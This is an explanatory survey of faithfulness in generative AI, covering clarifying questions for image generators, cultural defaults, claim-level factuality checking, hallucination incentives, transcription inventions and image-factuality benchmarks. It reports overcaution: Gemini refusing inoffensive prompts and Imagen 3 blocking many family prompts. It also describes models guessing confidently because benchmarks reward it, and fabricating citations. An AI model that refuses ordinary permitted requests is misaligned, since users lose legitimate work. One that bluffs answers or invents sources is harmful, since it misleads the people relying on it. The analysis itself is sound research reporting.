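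Hahn and colleagues tested the agents with a simulated user, a language model that had a detailed description of a target image and answered 15 questions per picture. The most successful agent wrote its questions from the conversation and a few general principles, without consulting the belief graph. On 30 design scenes, its score on an automatic measure of how well the image matched the description rose from 0.353 to 0.955. On a set of images with detailed human captions, the score rose from 0.371 to 0.662, a large gain but less than the doubling that Hahn and colleagues claim.

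In the human evaluation, raters picked an agent's image as the closest to the target in roughly 80 per cent of cases. This is only slightly above the 75 per cent expected by chance, because each comparison contained three agents' images and one ordinary image. In a separate survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91 per cent thought that clarifying questions could help them, and about 60 per cent thought this likely or very likely. The respondents were judging a proposed feature, so these figures reflect their expectations.

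A simulated user also never gets bored, and it always has a full description of the image it is asking for. The best agent tended to ask open questions such as "What else is present in the image?", which are easy to answer from that description. The café owner may not know the answer until she sees a draft. The simulated user in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) is stricter, and answers an open question with "Ask me about one specific thing." *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) makes answering easier by offering pictures. Someone who wants "an app icon for hiking" chooses from pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails, or types something else.

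Developers also have to decide when the assistant should stop asking questions. *Learning to Clarify* instructs the assistant to keep asking while anything that could matter to the user is unclear. Taken literally, that could mean a long series of questions, since almost any detail could matter to somebody. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, includes a narrower instruction to ask only if the missing information would change the answer. For generating pictures, the equivalent would be to ask only when a wrong guess would make the user reject the result. Under that rule, the assistant would ask about the date but not the bowl.

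### Gemini's historical images, February 2024

In early February 2024, Google launched a feature that let its Gemini app create images of people. Users soon found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google had paused the feature by 22 February (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On 23 February, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan conceded that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive" (Raghavan, 2024, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*).

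Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google's efforts to show a wide range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time and refused prompts that weren't inherently offensive.

If someone asks for "a nurse", the prompt usually leaves the nurse's ethnicity open. There is a good case for variety here, because a generator that always draws the same sort of person misrepresents who nurses are. Appearance is an implied requirement in a request for a historical picture of German soldiers in 1943, and a stated one in a request for "a white couple". Google's aim of showing variety suited the nurse request, but its system applied that aim to the other two as well. A novelist who wants Black Vikings in an alternative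 history can still ask for them, and a faithful image should then show them.

### Cultural defaults

Gemini wouldn't have been neutral without the aim of diversity, because a model without such an aim falls back on its training data. Multimodal systems often default to Western perspectives, according to the organisers of *Multimodal Alignment for a Pluralistic Society*, a 2026 workshop at the computer-vision conference CVPR.

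Nayak and colleagues tested how well four image generators, all since succeeded by newer models, met cultural expectations in ten countries. Their 983 prompts covered greetings, etiquette, religion, family life and celebrations, and three people from the relevant country rated each image. In 44 per cent of ratings, the image got less than full marks for matching the prompt. Raters reported problems with something the prompt stated in about 30 per cent of all ratings, and with something the culture implied in about 22 per cent. For example, a generator given the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" may draw the couple but leave out the sacred fire or the priest.

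In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two thirds of the complaints concerned things the prompt had stated. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and most concerned missing rituals, clothing or settings. The generators may know less about Japan and Iran, people there may expect more from a picture, or the prompts for those countries may have left out more detail. The study can't separate these explanations.

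Other work points to gaps in models' knowledge. Participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025) described images of their own countries as "kind of off", often because of the clothes. One from Kazakhstan said AI blends in features from neighbouring countries. When Choi and colleagues showed models a photograph of orange bags beside a rural Korean road, the models suggested safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers know them as sandbags for winter snow.

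A prompt rewriter can supply some of this knowledge. Nayak and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash add cultural details to the 200 prompts with the lowest scores, and an automatic rating of the resulting images rose from 7.3 to 8.4. That rating agrees only weakly with human ratings (a correlation of 0.30), so it is unclear whether people in those countries would see an improvement.

Expectations also vary within a country. The raters' agreement on how well an image matched its prompt was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) takes account of this by defining cultural alignment as what is plausible given the prompt, not as a fixed standard of correctness. This definition is reasonable for a test, but a plausible image of a Hindu wedding can still be wrong for a couple whose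 family follows different customs.

### Who sets the specification

People other than the user also have a claim on the result. Developers set limits, and the people in the picture, or people like them, have an interest in how it shows them.

Developers can set broad limits on what users may generate. In Nayak and colleagues' study, Google's Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because of policies against depicting children, while OpenAI's model blocked five. The prompts included "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple", which can't be illustrated without children. A ban on images of children is meant to protect them, but it also rules out much of family life. The rules in *Lens* instead restrict what the developer's own software may do to the user's request.

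Evidence can settle some of these conflicts. If a user in Canada asks for a picture of a Kazakh wedding and is happy with a mixture of Central Asian costumes, the picture may be faithful to what that user wants, but it is still wrong about Kazakh dress, as a reference photograph would show. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know. When there are several real traditions to choose from and evidence can't settle which to show, the user can reasonably choose, provided that the picture doesn't present one tradition as the only one.

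The developer's case for overriding a request is strongest when the harm would fall on someone other than the user, as with a realistic photograph of a meeting that never happened, and weakest on matters of taste. The method also matters, because a user who gets a refusal knows that a rule blocked the request and can rephrase it or use another tool, but may never notice if the picture is quietly altered instead, particularly if they know little about the subject.

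## Grounding generated text in documents, images and recordings

A generated paragraph often mixes supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict on the whole paragraph is too coarse. Researchers split the text into individual claims, check each against the evidence they can find, and report the share that is supported. They developed this method for text about documents and the wider world, but it also works for descriptions of photographs and transcripts of recordings.

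### Checking a text claim by claim

The method comes partly from a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues describe in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2023). A statement meets the standard if a reader who knows the context would accept it with "according to this source" in front.

Under AIS, one unsupported detail is enough to fail a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to give partial credit, because 40 per cent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They break a response y into a list A_y of "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information, and compute

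$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

where C is a source that the reader trusts, such as Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responds to, so refusals don't count against it.

Suppose a café owner gives a model this notice: "Soup night is on Thursday 12 March. Tickets cost £6. The leek soup contains cream." The model turns it into a paragraph for the café's website, in which a checker finds five claims.

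| Claim in the generated text | What the notice contains | True? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup night is on Thursday 12 March | The same date | Yes | Supported |
| The leek soup contains cream | The same statement | Yes | Supported |
| Leeks are related to onions | Nothing on this | Yes | True but not in the source |
| Tickets cost £8 | A price of £6 | No | False, and the source contradicts it |
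| The café has won an award for its soup | Nothing on this | No | False, and not in the source |

The notice supports two of the text's five claims, a score of 40 per cent. Someone who knew all the facts would accept three. The remark about onions does no harm here, but a contract summary that included a true statement missing from the contract could mislead readers about what the parties agreed. A checker that has only the notice also can't tell that the remark about onions is true and the claim about the award is false, because the notice mentions neither.

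*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates its three assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. The first two can fail even for a short notice. If the model writes that the soup isn't vegan, the checker has to decide whether the cream is enough to support that. A wrong ticket price lowers the score no more than a mistake about onions. The score also ignores omissions, and adding five trivial claims that the notice supports would raise it from 40 to 70 per cent with the price still wrong.

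Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 58.3 per cent of ChatGPT's claims and 71.5 per cent of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 to 16 per cent as the people became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography. The task has since become easy for models that can browse. OpenAI reported error rates of 1.0 to 5.7 per cent for five models from around the time of GPT-5 with browsing on, and 3.7 to 37.7 per cent for those five and two others with browsing off.

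Checking claims against their sources by hand is slow, so a language model usually does it. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates took around ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. SAFE, a widely used automatic checker, reads only the short snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim whose supporting passage is in a table or a footnote. Fan and colleagues built a checker that opens the sources, including PDFs, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts. Its judgements of whether the source supported the claim matched people's 87.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81.8 per cent for SAFE. The two people agreed with each other 92.5 per cent of the time.

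### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute such errors partly to the initial training and partly to how developers test models afterwards.

Their argument about initial training is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model as a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If err_c is the share of the test it gets wrong, and err is the share of errors among the statements it generates, then

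$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_c - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ, which should be small at this stage, measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. If nothing in the training data helps the model recognise the right date, err_c is close to a half and almost every date it generates will be wrong. A related result is that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids these errors but fits the training data very badly.

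Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

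Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering becomes

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. "I don't know" still scores 0. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
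|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Without a penalty for wrong answers, it averages 68 points if it guesses and 60 if it doesn't. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, guessing lowers its average to 36.

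The ranking of real models can also change with the scoring rule. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) asked models factual questions without letting them search. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0 per cent right and declined 1.9 per cent, while GPT-5 got 55.7 per cent right and declined 13.3 per cent. On accuracy alone, o3 leads, but if a point is deducted for each answer that was neither right nor declined, GPT-5 leads by 24.7 to 15.9 points per 100 questions.

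A model can avoid every error by never answering, but in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Kate Soule, who works on the company's models, points out that this would not be very useful. Under the penalty rule, a model that never answers scores 0, and one that answers only what it knows scores more. But the rule works only if a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that assigns 95 per cent confidence to answers that are right half the time will keep guessing under every penalty in the table. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models meet this condition.

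The evidence that benchmarks cause models to guess is weaker than the arithmetic showing that guessing raises scores. Kalai and colleagues counted how benchmarks treat "I don't know", but they didn't retrain a model under different scoring to measure the effect. Developers who face much the same leaderboards have also produced models that differ widely in how often they decline to answer. On the FACTS questions, Gemini 3 Pro declined 1.4 per cent and GPT-5 mini declined 67.6 per cent. Chris Hay says in the IBM article that reinforcement learning itself often rewards only correct answers. That would push models towards guessing even without leaderboards, but the spread on FACTS suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models decline.

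Changing the initial training may be harder. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, told IBM that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong next token might have other undesirable consequences. Some errors also have little to do with missing knowledge. A model that receives a price of £6 and writes £8 had the correct figure in its input, so a penalty for guessing would help only if the model had some sign that it might be wrong.

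### Text about images

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the earliest widely used test for descriptions of images. It measures what share of the common objects named in a caption aren't in the picture. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50 per cent. The hardest version includes questions about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork when there is a plate.

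Both tests check only whether objects are present. A caption can list every object correctly and still get a colour, a count or a sign's wording wrong. The multimodal part of FACTS checks more of the answer. For each of about 1,500 questions about images, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model fully described a mural of painted letters but failed because it said the artist's signature was white and inside the mural, when the signature is black and below the mural.

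Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score of the 15 models. It covered the essential facts in 67.7 per cent of answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8 per cent, but did both in only 46.9 per cent. A judge model assigns these verdicts, and human raters agreed with only 63.4 per cent of the contradictions it flagged.

Many errors about images arise because models rely on patterns in language. If descriptions of kitchens nearly always mention a sink, a model can predict "sink" after "a kitchen with" without using the picture, and using it would reduce training error only slightly. The same reliance probably explains why models shown a rabbit with four ears answered that it had two.

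In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) tested how much a photograph contributes to what models write about it. They collected posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, and kept three critiques by other users for each photograph. For 500 of the posts, models wrote critiques with the correct photograph, with a photograph from another post and with no photograph. The models always received the correct title and description. The researchers then measured how similar each critique was in topic to the human ones.

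GPT-5.5 scored 0.651 with the correct photograph, 0.579 with no photograph and 0.541 with the wrong one. Across all models and prompts, scores with the correct photograph averaged 0.104 higher than with the wrong one, but only about 0.03 higher than with none. One older model, LLaVA-1.6, scored higher without the photograph. Most of the similarity therefore came from the photographer's text and a general style of critique.

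The models do use the pictures, since the wrong picture always gave a lower score than no picture. The measure may also hide part of the effect. Human critiques of the same photograph scored only 0.514 against one another, which is lower than any of the models scored without seeing it. Such a measure gives high scores to broad, typical remarks and may give little credit for a specific observation, such as a distracting lamp post behind someone's head. The correct photograph helped the two strongest models more than average, adding 0.094 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.072 for GPT-5.5. Without a photograph, Kimi declined to critique 11 per cent of posts, which may account for part of its gain.

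### Transcripts of speech

Every phrase in a transcript is a claim that someone said it in the recording. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper generates text one token at a time, as a chatbot does, so it can add a fluent sentence where the speaker only paused. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38 per cent were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers with long pauses, which often occur with aphasia, a language disorder.

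Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription accuracy, hides this problem because it counts all word errors equally. It adds up the wrong, missing and extra words and divides by the number of words spoken. In a recording of 1,000 words, an invented ten-word sentence about a patient's medicine adds one percentage point, the same as ten misheard articles such as "a" or "the". A reader might notice the misheard articles, but the invented sentence reads naturally, and if the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can check the sentence against it.

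Later work suggests that the fault can be partly fixed. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) traced more than 75 per cent of a large Whisper model's hallucinations on recordings without speech to three of the 20 attention heads in its decoder, the part that writes the text. Retraining those three heads on such recordings reduced the hallucinations by more than 80 per cent and raised the word error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points. The recordings were of sounds such as street noise, so the result may not fully apply to pauses in conversation.

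### Current scores

The FACTS suite, which Google released in December 2025, has four parts. Grounding tests long answers that must rely only on a supplied document. The multimodal part uses the image questions above, Parametric tests knowledge without search, and Search gives every model the same search engine. These are some of the scores that Cheng and colleagues reported, in per cent:

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | Average |
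|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 46 | 76 | 84 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74 | 47 | 63 | 64 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 70 | 44 | 56 | 78 | 62 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 26 | 59 | 75 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62 | 39 | 31 | 73 | 51 |

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 per cent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35 per cent fewer on Parametric. But it did worse on Grounding, by more than the margin of error, so knowing more and searching better evidently don't make a model keep to the document it was given.

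All these models now have successors. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.2 had the highest Grounding score in March 2026, at 76.17 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest Search and Parametric scores, at 85.56 and 78.93. In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Hacks/Hackers advises caution about the rankings because Google makes both the benchmark and the leading model, but credits Google with keeping some questions private and publishing its methods.

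The accuracy of the judges is a bigger concern for the Grounding scores. Two models judge whether each answer keeps to its document, and Cheng and colleagues compared their judgments with people's on 320 answers. The published precision and recall imply that people found 68 of those answers ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 of the 68 and GPT-5 flagged 46, but GPT-5 also rejected 69 answers that people had accepted. A judge that approved every answer would have agreed with people more often than either model did, though it would have found no errors. The score is therefore only a rough estimate of how often answers are grounded, and small differences between models mean little. Changing the judges also makes scores hard to compare over time. The leading model scored 83.6 per cent in the first version (Google DeepMind, 2024), which used different judges.

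Answers must also be useful to pass, because otherwise a model could raise its score by being vague. For example, if someone asks for the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, the reply that it is "renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too" agrees with the document but fails because it leaves out the specifics.

AA-Omniscience, a newer test from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models credit for admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. It measures how often a model invents an answer when it doesn't have the right one. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that Grok 4.20 set a record with a rate of 22 per cent. In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2 per cent for an unreleased Google model, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 per cent of questions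 correctly. The 45 per cent threshold matters because a model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of 0.

The 4.2 per cent figure is second-hand, and Voss presents it as a rate for factual questions in general. If the current test still uses the definition The Decoder describes, a model that answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly would have invented 21 answers and declined 479. Even so, the large drop from 22 per cent suggests that developers can train models to guess much less.

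### What search and citations fix

A search tool can supply evidence that a model lacks, and citations let readers check the result. *HalluHard* measures how many errors remain, using 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two questions from a simulated user. Outside programming, the models have to cite a source for their factual claims. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30 per cent, compared with 60 per cent without search. This is far worse than current results on biographies, partly because Fan and colleagues chose specialised subjects. Errors also build up over a conversation because later answers rely on earlier ones.

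Fan and colleagues check separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's faulty references on the research questions from 38.6 to 7 per cent, and its unsupported content from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. If both rates count the same claims, at least 22.5 per cent of the claims made with search cited a real source that didn't support them. One model cited the paper behind the SimpleQA benchmark for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but the benchmark's questions must have answers that don't change over time.

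Small changes of wording cause many errors in text generated from search results. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. In one, PerplexityAI changed a baseball player's Pitcher of the Week award to Pitcher of the Year. Search can also return a source that is wrong, and one of the 30 errors came from a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself. PerplexityAI's citations gave little indication of which statements were correct.

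Kalai and colleagues point out that the incentive to guess remains when a search finds nothing useful. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *HalluHard*, models that reasoned more tended to write longer answers with more claims, and so had more chances to be wrong.

Anyone can detect an invented source by looking it up, but many lawyers apparently haven't done so. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier, though some of the increase may come from wider use of AI or closer scrutiny by courts. Checking whether a real source supports a claim takes longer. Fan and colleagues' postgraduates took about five minutes per claim, and at that pace a reader would need nearly two hours to check an answer that made 20 claims.

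## Grounding generated images in facts

A picture contains a factual claim if someone could identify part of it as wrong without knowing what the user wanted. A painting of an unnamed valley contains almost no such claims, but if the caption reads "The Rhône valley in January", leafy vines become an error. Labels, axes, arrows and names have the same effect, so a map, a chart or a portrait of a named person can be false.

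An image should get some facts right even when the prompt doesn't state them. A maple leaf in summer, for example, should be green whether or not the prompt mentions the colour. *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the prompt "a red sphere on a table", which states everything needed to check the image, with "a convex lens converges parallel light rays", which requires the image to obey a rule of optics.

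### Three ways to get a fact wrong

One of the KnowVis prompts asks for a torii gate at the entrance of a traditional Japanese shrine. A torii has two upright pillars and a crossbar, usually with a second beam below. An image generator can fail here in three ways:

- It lacks the fact. It doesn't know what distinguishes a torii, and draws a Chinese archway with tiled eaves.
- It has the fact but doesn't draw it. Asked in words, it would describe the gate correctly, but the picture still shows the archway.
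- It draws the torii correctly and adds something false, such as a caption with an invented date of construction.

The first two failures can produce identical pictures but need different remedies. A model that lacks a fact could get it from a reference photograph or a web search, while a model that already has the fact needs to get better at using it.

### Missing facts and undrawn ones

One way to investigate a factual error in a generated image is to state the fact in the prompt and generate the image again. If the new image is correct, the model was already able to draw what the fact describes.

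Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, ran an early version of this experiment. Their 1,000 prompts about culture, time and space, and natural science hint at a subject without naming it. "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", for example, calls for a violin. GPT-4o rated each image from 0 to 2 for consistency with the prompt (C), realism (R) and aesthetic quality (A), which combine into

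$$\text{WiScore} = \frac{0.7\,C + 0.2\,R + 0.1\,A}{2}.$$

A beautiful, realistic picture of the wrong instrument can score 0.3 overall even if it gets 0 for consistency. That is high for a wrong picture, given that the 20 models' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70.

GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to name their subjects, changing "the plant often gifted on Mother's Day" to "Carnation". Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.62 to 0.88, and nearly all the other models improved substantially. Much of the original difficulty was therefore in working out what to draw.

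Rewriting the prompts doesn't by itself show whether the model lacks a fact or has it but doesn't use it. A better clue comes from BAGEL, an open model that handles both text and images. Niu and colleagues also let it reason in words before generating images from the original prompts, without giving it the answers.

| BAGEL's WiScore | Original prompt | Original prompt, reasoning first | Rewritten prompt |
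|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural prompts | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Chemistry prompts | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| All prompts | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

On the cultural prompts, reasoning helped more than rewriting, so BAGEL apparently had most of those facts but wasn't using them. In chemistry, reasoning helped less than half as much as rewriting, which suggests that BAGEL lacked some of the chemistry knowledge or couldn't work it out.

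The top scores on WISE now leave little room for improvement. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports scores of 0.80 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and 0.89 for Qwen-Image with the paper's method added, using the original judge.

KnowVis, a newer benchmark, breaks the problem down further. Yu and colleagues, who created it, work at KlingAI, which makes one of the image generators they tested. The benchmark has two parts, called views. The Skill-Tree view has 1,622 prompts covering 240 narrow points of knowledge, such as the parts of Japanese architecture. The Generalized view has 550 open-ended prompts, many of which combine several points. One prompt asks for an adult and a child pushing a door from opposite sides so that it stays still, with the adult near the hinge, the child far from it, and arrows showing the forces.

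Each prompt comes with a checklist of required items. If r_i is 1 when the image passes item i and 0 when it fails, the two views score an image with N items as

$$S_{\text{Skill-Tree}} = \prod_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad S_{\text{Generalized}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i.$$

The torii prompt requires a gate-like structure, the features of a torii, and a setting that looks like the entrance to a shrine. An image that meets only two of these three requirements scores 0 under the first formula and would score 0.67 under the second.

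Each item also has a type, so a developer can see whether a model failed on an object, a relation between objects or a label. Models generally passed the checks on objects more often than those on relations and labels. A picture of the door might include both people but have an arrow pointing the wrong way. A failed item shows where the error is, but not its cause. The model may have lacked the information about which way the arrow should point, or it may have had that information and still drawn the arrow badly.

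To explore the cause, Yu and colleagues rewrote 240 Skill-Tree prompts as direct visual instructions that included the relevant facts. The share of images that passed rose from 27.1 to 40.8 per cent. It rose from 13.2 to 26.3 per cent on prompts that require reasoning, and from 33.3 to 66.7 per cent on prompts that only hint at the fact. However, just 33 of the full set of 1,622 prompts are of this last type, so the 240 probably included very few.

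Supplying the facts removed only about a fifth of the failures. This looks much less encouraging than the WISE result, partly because the scoring is harsher. An image that goes from three errors to one scores higher on WISE but no higher on Skill-Tree. Yu and colleagues also caution that rewriting changes how many instructions the model has to follow, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate missing knowledge from failed rendering. They plan to write pairs of prompts that differ, as far as possible, only in whether they state the fact.

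### Which models drew the facts correctly

Yu and colleagues tested ten generators, using images archived by April 2026. On the 240 Skill-Tree prompts, the ranking from best to worst was Nano Banana 2, Seedream 5.0 Lite, Recraft V4, HunyuanImage 3.0, Qwen-Image 2.0, Wan 2.7 Pro, FLUX.2 Pro, Seedream 4.5, Kling Image 3.0 Omni and Midjourney V7. KlingAI's own model came ninth, so there is no sign that the company designed the test to favor it.

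On 100 of the Generalized prompts, Nano Banana 2 also led on correct knowledge and on people's overall satisfaction. Midjourney V7 did well on aesthetics but poorly on knowledge. Kling's model was comparable to the others on prompts that needed no special knowledge, so its low rank is probably not due to a general weakness in image generation.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the checklists and ranked a Google model first. Judging the images with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced the same top three in the same order, which reduces the concern that Gemini favoured a Google model. The absolute scores are less reliable than the ranking. On 480 images, Gemini's judgments matched people's on 94.5 per cent of individual items and 88.1 per cent of whole images, but it missed about a fifth of the items that people had marked as failed. When Yu and colleagues reran the judge with the same settings,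 it missed about a quarter.

Still, the checklist's scores match people's verdicts much better than general measures of similarity between text and image do. Across three broad areas of knowledge, their rank correlations with those verdicts were 0.88 to 0.95, compared with −0.12 to 0.22 for CLIPScore.

False additions are harder to find in these results. KnowVis has optional items for details that a model might add unasked, such as a caption beside the torii, but they don't count towards correctness, so a perfect torii with a false caption passes the Skill-Tree test. The optional items count towards a separate "knowledge richness" score, which gives 0 for either a wrong caption or no caption, so it can't distinguish a model that invents details from one that leaves them out.

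*Knowledge Visualization* (2026) examined failures from four generators and found that the most common category was missing key objects or irrelevant extra ones, which it counts together. Someone using a diagram would want to know which error had occurred, because an omission may leave a visible gap, while an addition looks like information.

### Exam diagrams and mathematics

*GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on 1,000 drawing questions in ten subjects, including chemistry, geography and music. The prompts average 75 words. Each question has a reference picture and about seven scoring points, such as "Does the molecule contain exactly 8 carbon atoms?" GPT-5 marks these points using the reference picture, then rates spelling, logical consistency and readability from 0 to 2.

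The strict score is the percentage of images that get every point right and score 2 on all three ratings, although a 2 still allows tiny errors. The relaxed score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.7 for the points and 0.1 for each rating. An image that misses one of seven equally weighted points but is otherwise perfect fails the strict test and gets a relaxed score of 90 per cent.

| Model | Strict score (%) | Relaxed score (%) |
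|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1 | 62.2 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 2.4 | 42.3 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 1.5 | 35.3 |

The strict score is more useful than the relaxed one to a teacher who wants to print a diagram. Nano Banana Pro had a relaxed score of 93, but about three in ten of its images contained an error that would matter in an exam. Its strict score was 97.6 per cent in history, 60.2 in chemistry and 55.6 in mathematics. A bond attached to the wrong atom makes a different molecule, whereas a slightly misplaced object in a history picture may do no harm.

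Wang and colleagues argue that open models often have the necessary knowledge but can't turn it into a readable figure. Their example is a history map on which FLUX.2 dev highlighted Egypt, Iran, India and China correctly but didn't put the right graphics in them. One map is weak evidence for this, and BAGEL's chemistry scores suggest that missing knowledge matters too.

The latest strict GenExam score, 74.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, is second-hand, cited in *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026). The paper also cites a pass rate of 53.7 per cent for Nano Banana Pro on MathGen, which tests pictures of mathematical content such as angles, functions and sets. MathGen uses software to read text and trace outlines, so it can measure an angle that a judge model would estimate. Nano Banana Pro scored a similar 55.6 per cent in mathematics on GenExam, although the two tests use different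 questions and methods.

### Searching before drawing

Suppose the café owner asks a generator that can search the web, such as Nano Banana Pro, for a poster of the town's mayor opening soup night. The system has to get through four steps, and each has its own characteristic error:

1. Retrieve: the system sends queries and collects pages and photographs. It may find only the previous mayor.
2. Select: it chooses which results to use. It may pick a photograph in which the mayor is standing beside her deputy, and take the deputy's face.
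3. Plan: it writes a description of the poster, with the people, wording and layout. It may leave out the date or put the mayor's name under someone else.
4. Render: the image network draws the plan. The face may drift towards a typical face for a mayor, or a letter may go missing from her name.

Later steps don't repair earlier ones. If the system retrieves the wrong mayor, excellent rendering only makes the mistake more convincing.

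A date can pass from one step to the next as text, but a written description of a face fits many people, so the image network needs the photograph itself. Even then, small features can disappear when an encoder converts the photograph. If the owner uploads her own photograph of the mayor, she removes the risk of a bad search, but the system can still plan the poster or draw the face badly.

Choosing a good reference takes some care. For some KnowVis checklist items, a software agent searches Wikimedia Commons for reference pictures to help the judge. It fetches up to three, checks that they are sharp, complete and typical of the subject, and can repeat the search once. A person then reviews the choice. The café owner may have to do that review herself, and the finished poster doesn't show which photograph the system used.

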